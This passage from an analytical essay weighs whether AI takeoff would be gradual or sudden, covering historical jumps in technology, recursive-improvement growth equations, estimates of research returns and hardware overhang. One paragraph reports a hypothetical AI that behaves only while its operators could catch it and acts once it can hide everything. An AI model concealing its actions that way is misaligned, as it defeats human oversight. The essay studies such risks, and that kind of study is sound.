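Hanson's explanation also relies on culture. People have had roughly modern brains for about 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. If a better brain were enough, it is hard to see why farming took so long. Hanson thinks the important change was that humans could copy one another well enough for useful practices to accumulate, and that much of our power lies in those shared practices. An AI might therefore have a better mind than any single person and still be far less capable than humanity.

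Culture may have had its own threshold, though. Ngo cited research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how faithfully skills pass from one individual to another. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90 percent of the time, the skill gets through about ten links on average before the chain breaks. At 95 percent it gets through about twenty. This is the same arithmetic as for the atomic pile below k = 1, and it means that slow improvements in memory and attention could have led to rapid growth in culture.

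It is unclear whether this makes a sudden jump in AI more or less likely. Programs can be copied perfectly, and developers train language models on much of what people have written, so an AI doesn't need 300,000 years to catch up. But the models absorbed that record over many generations of gradual improvement. If access to human culture were enough to cause a jump, it should have done so by now. An AI that could add to the record as quickly as it reads might still cause one.

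### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's claim that worse versions come first is partly about history, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set out to check it. The group collected around ninety suggestions of sudden technological change, many through questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs.

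The researchers extended each earlier trend and worked out how many years early a new record had arrived. In their example, a quantity that has been growing by 2 a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. They noted every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They also judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a jump to stand out, and called the jumps that did "robust".

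*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends studied. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, and the paper describes each of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
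| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
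| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even in this sample, the average chance of such a jump was about 0.1 percent per trend per year.

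The jumps also tended to occur where we would expect them if Christiano's argument were right. Sixteen trends measured something other than the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends came closer to measuring what the product was for, and they averaged 0.3. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. Six trends is a small sample, but the results support the idea that progress is smoother where people are directly trying to make it.

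Other cases fit Yudkowsky's picture better. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they could not set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were much faster than ships, so the record jumped. Someone who had followed the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump, but not someone who had followed only Atlantic crossings. An AI's abilities might likewise improve gradually while their effects change suddenly.

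The size of a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* is based on linear or exponential growth in ship size. Naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and measured against that trend the jump is only 11 or 13 years. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate should therefore be less surprised by a leap than someone who expects it to be linear.

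These figures are also hard to apply to AI because AI now advances so much in a year. Suppose the existing trend would take AI from human level to superintelligence in eight years, and one system does it in a week. That would be a hard takeoff, but AI Impacts would measure it as an eight-year jump, too small for its list. The rarity of century-long jumps is therefore weak evidence about the chance of an eight-year one.

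The study found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in either of its two AI trends. One was the performance of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 contest. On Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities, the highest score among reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) rose from about 145 to 159 between March 2025 and March 2026, in eight steps of less than three points each. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Grace had noticed that sharp changes in growth rate often coincided with jumps, so the acceleration may be a reason to watch for one.

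### Forerunners that only show afterwards

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that people could always find forerunners of a sudden takeoff after the event. For example, there was an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before Fermi's went critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't slightly slower aircraft. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his point that progress may look gradual in hindsight, when people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

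Yudkowsky and Christiano applied the analogy of the nuclear pile to self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a chain reaction behaves very differently at k = 0.999 and at k = 1.001, and that the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour before the great one. He is right that a tiny difference in k separates a process that stops from one that doesn't. But an AI at 0.999 would be far from mediocre, since each human improvement would eventually lead to about a thousand more. The disagreement is therefore about how long AI systems would spend just below the threshold, which can't be inferred from the pile.

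Some of Yudkowsky's examples don't need any jump in ability. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it, but it might act as soon as it can hide everything. Rules and habits can also hold back the economic effects of AI until some system is powerful enough to get around them. World output might stay on trend until then, and Christiano's economic test would give no warning.

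This defence makes smooth progress almost useless as evidence, since a jump could still follow any amount of it. Christiano's position is easier to test because it predicts useful, widely sold AI some years before overwhelmingly powerful AI. During the debate, he still put about 30 percent on a fast takeoff by his own economic test, and 10 to 20 percent on something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario.

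### Few large ideas or many small ones?

If AI improves through thousands of small ideas, no single discovery is likely to cause a jump. Recent work on language models complicates this argument. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed, and found that together they explained less than a tenfold gain.

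MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same research group, attributes most of the remaining progress to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computing used. The main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs is modest in small models and huge in large ones.

This complicates both sides' arguments. A few ideas mattered far more than the others, as Yudkowsky would expect. But they didn't cause a sudden jump, because researchers found them when computers were relatively weak, and the gains arrived as companies built bigger machines. Had researchers discovered the transformer ten years later, with far more computing power available, much of the same gain might have come at once. Ngo had suggested that if ideas are worth more when computing power is plentiful, an important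 idea would cause a bigger jump the later it was found.

### Byrnes's "simple core"

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks such an idea has yet to be found. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose learning method has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome. Eight billion people share one brain design, and with it they can learn to farm, run companies and do physics. A person can also learn to control a new kind of robot in a few hours, without a redesigned brain. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI to do so with very little computing power, and thinks an AI of human level might need only a single gaming graphics card.

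He guesses that getting from the first clearly impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. Two years would be a slow takeoff by Yudkowsky's 2001 table. At the low end, one training run might reach both points in the same week.

The jump Byrnes expects doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Once researchers had done the hard work of getting such a program to the level of a skilled human, getting it far beyond any human took little extra work. Byrnes therefore expects most of the research to happen while the new method still looks unimpressive, and the critical stage to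 be over by the time an AI is good enough to improve itself.

One objection is that somebody would already have found a method this powerful. Byrnes concedes that people rarely take many years longer than necessary to make a breakthrough in a profitable technology, though he names a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Christiano's reasoning suggests another objection, that speed, copying and size could make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so developers would use up these advantages gradually. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something slow held it back, and he can't see what that would be. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because researchers often discover a bottleneck only when they run into it.

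In the LessWrong comments on *Foom and doom 1*, one reader questioned the premise by quoting the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another commenter gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with modest computing power would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of better-funded groups. The same commenter gave a 10 percent chance of a smaller jump, worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. Others expected the first versions of any new method to work badly, because first versions usually do.

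The steady gains of language models are weaker evidence against Byrnes than against Yudkowsky, because Byrnes is predicting a different kind of AI. His later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), starts from three estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. He thinks these improvements come largely from language models' dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. He may be right, but then nearly all existing measurements are of the wrong kind of AI to test his theory.

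Byrnes also expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. He expects people to find the new method in a world much like the present one. If language models were good enough to find a simple core of intelligence themselves, the jump would begin in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

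## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

When an AI improves its own software, it becomes better at research, which helps with the next improvement. But researchers usually find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. Each improvement makes the next one easier only if the AI's gain in ability outweighs this added difficulty.

Yudkowsky's earliest version of the argument left out the second effect. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky 2001), a revision of a 1996 essay, assumes that computing speeds double every two years and that AIs then take over the research. Two years after AIs match human researchers, their speed doubles. They can now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, and later ones take six months, three months and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence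 Explosions*, credits the same series to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

Most of those four years would count as a slow takeoff in Yudkowsky's 2001 table, but the end would not. After ten doublings the AIs are about a thousand times faster, and all the later doublings together take less than a day and a half.

The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and the doublings come every two years forever. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows.

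It also assumes that researchers work twice as fast when chips are twice as fast, which isn't true of human engineers. In the 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers much faster computers. He guessed that chips would then double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because computer speed wasn't what held the engineers back. An AI that runs on the chips it designs would gain far more from a faster chip, though it would still have to wait for a factory to make the chip.

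### Returns on thought

By 2013, Yudkowsky was treating the size of these returns as an open problem. He used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much extra thinking an AI can do after using its existing thinking to make its mind larger, faster or better designed.

He sketched a case for small returns. Many computing problems take exponentially more effort to make steady gains, because the number of possible answers grows so quickly. Suppose w units of thought improve an AI by only the logarithm of w, and the AI adds this gain to its next effort. If it starts with 100 units, the improvement is 4.605 in the first round, 4.650 in the second and 4.651 in the third, so almost everything the AI will ever gain comes from the first round.

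His case for large returns began with human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve. He added, as in his reply about Engelbart, that people have never been able to use their inventions to build themselves better brains, so the growth of civilization may be a poor guide to an AI that can. The fossil record is decent evidence that progress doesn't become drastically harder just below the human level, but much weaker evidence about higher levels, which no species has reached.

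Bostrom expressed the two effects as a ratio in *Superintelligence*, where a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. People supply most of the effort at first, and later the system does. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. The ratio is a good way to organize the question, but it can't be calculated because nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence.

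### The growth equation

Economists who study AI research mostly get around this by measuring software efficiency instead, usually written A. If A doubles, an AI needs half as much computing power to do the same work, so the same computers can run twice as many copies of it. The equation they use comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

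L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for people duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent if research effort stays the same.

As long as people do the research, L grows only when somebody hires more of them. But if AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of computers, L grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research, r = λ/β, must exceed 1. Progress can therefore speed up even if each new idea is harder to find than the last, provided the workforce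 grows fast enough to compensate.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long. If the first takes three months, infinitely many doublings take 3/(1 − 0.933), or about 45 months. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so the total time grows without limit. The table compares these with two other cases, all with a first doubling of three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

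| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.63 times | 8 months | 2.4 days |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 22 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The same | 30 months | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 times | 42 months | 84 months |

Runaway growth need not be a hard takeoff. At r = 1.2, the equation eventually gives infinite efficiency, but the first thousandfold gain takes almost two years and the next takes most of another year. The remaining doublings would not fit into a single day until software had doubled more than 100 times, a gain of about 10^31, which nobody could expect from better programs on the same computers. At r = 3, after eight months of rapid progress, a second thousandfold gain takes less than three days. The early hard takeoff scenario needs returns well above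 the dividing line, or a first doubling far shorter than three months.

Knowing r isn't enough to work out the pace, either. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the same series ends after about 27 months instead of 45, because the AIs duplicate less of one another's work.

The r = 0.8 case may also be less reassuring than the word "fizzle" suggests, because software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in three and a half years. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a similar example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months before slowing down. They thought this might be roughly as fast as the most powerful AI systems were improving at the time, but the systems in their example could already do all of AI research.

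### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that each improvement makes the next one easier. An intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating until machines far surpass people, and he thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He argues that the history of research suggests the opposite, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

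The standard evidence comes from the chip industry. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported that doubling the density of chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress has required ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

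This is good evidence that β is above zero. But β has to be larger than λ to prevent runaway growth, and the chip figures suggest that it isn't. An eighteenfold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about twenty times over the same four decades, so r for chips is around 5. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of researchers, chips would have improved faster and faster, even though they are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find.

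Thorstad also argues that large increases in inputs tend to produce much smaller increases in intelligence. Computer chess seems to support this. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years and found that they rose in an almost straight line, although computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them.

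The line is straight partly because of the Elo scale. A 100-point lead gives odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Steady growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither Elo nor the odds measure how much better a program would be at writing chess programs, which is what the feedback depends on.

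Thorstad's case holds up best on how long high returns could last. Some improvements can happen only once. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Code that runs at 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast on that chip. If β rises as researchers use up gains like these, r could be above 1 when AIs take over the research and fall below 1 long before superintelligence. The history of chip improvements can't rule this out for software.

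### Estimates of r

Davidson built an early formal model of AI takeoff in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Two years later, he and Eth tried to estimate r from past research. If r is the same for people and AIs, it should show in how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of human research effort.

For image recognition, Forethought reports a median of 1.4 from work by Epoch AI, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central figures for other kinds of software vary more: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AIs, and 3.5 for programs that solve one type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson settled on a range of 1 to 4 for AI software, then reduced it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of computing power.

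Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers who work with Epoch AI's data, were more doubtful in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers and got a median r of about 1.9 for language models. They then measured it by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. With computing weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while language models became about three times more efficient a year. This gives an r of just under 1.

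In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared a new estimate with the published ones, including one for chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one for vision by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI in general | | 1–4 |
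| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The estimates also rely on the same few records of past progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

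The feedback is also weaker if experiments need a lot of computing power, because a software explosion adds AI researchers but not chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill worked out a simple case in which labour accounts for only a third of research output. Only a third of r then counts towards the feedback, so all their estimates fall below 1, and even the 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63. Forethought reduced r by less because experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve. Nobody has good evidence on how large the reduction should be.

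### Progress that depended on bigger computers

Researchers usually infer gains in software efficiency. They estimate how much a model's abilities have improved, subtract what extra computing would have achieved on its own, and attribute the rest to software. Suppose that in one year AI improves as much as it would have with twenty times the computing power and no new ideas. If companies used five times as much computing power that year, the estimated software gain is fourfold. If they used only twice as much, it is tenfold.

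The resulting figures differ widely. An older estimate was that language models become three times more efficient each year. Anson Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a figure of about tenfold for everything that goes into a model. If research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r would be 1 on the first estimate, 1.6 on the second and 2.1 on the third.

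In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power went into training the company's models, and that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains. If he is right, older estimates of software's contribution and of r were too low.

But the size of past gains is only part of the difficulty, because many of them, like the transformer, help mainly on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI's capability is its training compute multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or that same compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles the AI's capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless compute also increases.

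Computing power grew while algorithms improved, so it is hard to tell from the historical data how much of the gain would have happened with computing power fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' research on the origins of algorithmic progress implies gains of about 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. Under the same assumption about inputs, those rates give an r of roughly 0.4 for small models and 0.8 for the largest. Kaplan's figures don't settle how much progress depended on computing power either. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the algorithms that companies found by running experiments with enormous amounts of it may not show what AIs could find without more.

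The measures of research effort are no better. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's own research leaves out the academic research that its staff read and used. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

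Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers should run experiments instead of analyzing the old data further. Laboratories could give different teams random amounts of computing power and compare how many useful ideas each team finds. They could also test which ideas from small models still work in large ones, and how much of the apparent improvement in software comes from better data. An early reader of the post objected that it would be more useful to study whether AI is getting better at the things research demands, such as learning on the job from a few examples. The objection is fair, since an accurate value of r matters only once AIs can do the research. But r also determines whether a burst of progress sustains itself, and the experiments Ho and Whitfill describe could narrow the estimate of r in a way that another regression on paper counts couldn't.

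### What the 2026 models add

The simple equation assumes that AIs already do all the research. Several papers from 2026 examine the earlier period, when people and AIs still share the work.

Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: the returns to research (r), the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides, and the extra capability that more efficient software provides. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points have to double the amount of research done, so each point has to add about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, switching to it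 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the real figure at 9 percent. They assumed that AI made almost no difference to engineers' productivity in February 2025, and that models sixteen points better made engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's own staff reported. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. They considered the fourfold figure very likely too high, so they concluded that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

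I would expect this conclusion to be fragile.

If software efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, and the paper's other figures stay the same, the required gain falls from 15 percent a point to about 9 percent. At tenfold it falls to about 7 percent. The productivity gain of 9 percent a point is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. If productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, for example, the average would still be 9 percent, but the gain over the last four would be 19 percent a point.

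Acceleration could also be temporary. AI may speed up some parts of research far more than others, especially parts where a computer can check the answer. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each of which uses 50 units of computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one step by a factor of a thousand and can't improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to just over 50 and stays there. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also consider AI that becomes extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case software would improve rapidly with little effect on the economy.

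Tadepalli objects to another simplification in the basic equation, that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the computers can run, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, more AIs work on the tasks they can already do, while progress is limited by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AIs has to cover more and more tasks. A software explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

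To estimate capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of task AI can complete half the time. By this measure, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. The estimated returns on capability are 3.45, well above 1, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The returns on efficiency are 1.07, as in the table above. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for every input, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. This shouldn't be read as a 49 percent chance of an explosion, because the ranges come from past AI development and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. More usefully, the speed of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency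 gains and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the research productivity that each improvement adds with the productivity lost as ideas get harder to find. Rapid progress alone doesn't show whether this ratio is above 1, because more money and more computers can make AI improve quickly even when it is below 1. A ratio slightly above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress.

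In Burtsev's model, growing returns also need not produce a single winner. Suppose there are only two laboratories, and each improvement at either one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because each improvement leads to 1.2 more across the two.

Ord questions the infinite growth that these equations produce. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but real AIs improve in rounds, because each system has to be built before it can help build the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because it has to cross the gap each time. If every round of AI improvement takes at least some fixed time, growth can be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by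 any particular date, however large the gain in each round. The four-year series from 1996 reaches infinity only because the length of its rounds shrinks towards zero.

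## Whether the process could take hours or days

Growing returns make each step of a takeoff shorter than the last, but they don't determine how long the first step takes. The early texts' estimate of hours came from comparing computers with brains.

### Why hours seemed plausible

Processor clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire. If an AI thought five million times faster than a person, it would do a century of thinking in about ten minutes.

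But a brain carries out a huge number of its slow steps at once. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky counted 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and treated each signal across one as roughly equal to one arithmetic operation. At 200 signals a second, that makes up to 2 × 10^16 operations a second. A chip doing a billion operations a second would need about 230 days to perform that many. Fast transistors therefore produce fast thought only if the AI has a great many chips or needs far fewer operations than a brain. Yudkowsky also warned in the paper that the advantages of ordinary programs would "not necessarily carry over to real AI".

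Copying a program also takes only minutes, whereas raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. Yudkowsky thought AIs might share memories and skills directly. A seed AI could edit its own code and run the new version without waiting for a programmer. It might also get more hardware quickly, because an impressive result could attract enough money to buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power. He estimated that the human prefrontal cortex took five million years to grow about sixfold relative to other primates, while computing power grew that much in 3.9 years under Moore's law.

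### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists and that a newly efficient AI could use at once. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that the overhang grows the longer AI takes to build. More computing power also makes AI easier to build, so researchers need less insight as the years pass, and somebody eventually succeeds. All else being equal, he expected a larger overhang to mean "a faster maximum hard takeoff speed". The AI might also be less intelligent when takeoff first became possible.

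Suppose a company owns a million AI chips, and its first human-level AI needs 1,000 of them to think at human speed, so the company can run 1,000 copies. A better algorithm then cuts the requirement to 10 chips. The company can now run 100,000 copies at human speed, or 1,000 copies that each think a hundred times faster than a person and finish a year's thinking in under four days. If the original AI had arrived ten years later, and the computing power the company could afford had doubled every two years, the company could have run 32,000 copies before anyone improved the algorithm.

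The example assumes that the chips are otherwise idle and that the new algorithm works on a model that is already trained. The fast version also assumes that one copy can spread its thinking over 1,000 chips, which may be impossible if each step depends on the one before. This matters because running more copies isn't equivalent to running one copy faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats new insights as serial, so that adding copies doesn't produce them sooner, but an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could still fit a year of such insights into a few days.

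In *Why early singularities are softer*, a 2010 blog post about a talk with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg considered how the arrival date of human-level AI would affect the speed of takeoff. He discussed two possible reasons why such AI doesn't exist yet. If the obstacle is hardware, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford a big enough computer. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware grows. If the obstacle is a missing idea, chips will keep improving long after they are good enough, and whoever finds the idea can run many copies immediately. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

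He suspected that the main obstacle was a lack of ideas. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He also doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. But if adding people doesn't speed up research much, adding copies of an AI won't either. For the overhang to cause the sharp takeoff he feared, it would then have to let the AI think faster or better, not just run in more copies.

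An early takeoff may have an overhang too, because training a modern AI takes far more computing than running it. A training run of 10^29 operations over 100 days averages about 1.2 × 10^22 operations a second. If one copy needs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, the maximum for a brain on Yudkowsky's figures, the chips that trained the AI can run nearly 600,000 copies of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

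This gap also weakens a case for developing AI as fast as possible. Some people worried about AI risk argued that if the smartest AIs always needed most of the world's chips, no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of very fast ones. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument and calls racing ahead suicidal while alignment is so far from solved. Keeping every chip busy with training wouldn't remove the overhang, since a company could use the same chips to run copies the next day.

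### Training takes months

The seed AI described in 2001 would rewrite its code and restart. Today's AIs can't improve themselves so directly, because their abilities depend on billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Nobody knows how to write better numbers by hand. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If a takeoff needed ten generations of AI in one week, each generation would have to be designed, trained and tested in less than 17 hours.

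Better algorithms can shorten training, but an efficiency gain used to shorten a run doesn't also make the model smarter. Cutting a run from 90 days to nine hours requires a 240-fold gain. Even if efficiency rose tenfold a year, developers would need nearly two and a half years for that alone.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay with a simple model. The model starts when AI has just taken over AI research and software is improving about ten times faster than in 2025. For different rates of acceleration, the table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in the model. Real software would not reach that point.

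| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The bottom row also assumes a much faster start, but even with no retraining, acceleration takes more than five weeks. Retraining matters less if automation comes gradually, because developers can shorten their training runs along the way. On Forethought's central assumptions, retraining then makes acceleration take only about 20 percent longer.

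The main way around the limit is to improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers can give it better tools and instructions, make it cheaper to run, or train the finished model further on particular skills. For a takeoff to last only days, gains like these would have to account for most of the progress from human level to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these methods can improve a model.

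In Byrnes's scenario, a new kind of AI passes from human level to superintelligence during a single training run, so the takeoff could be over in days even if the run lasted months. The AI's capabilities would have to rise very steeply within the run, so the scenario depends on his claim that intelligence has a simple core.

### Experiments take chips
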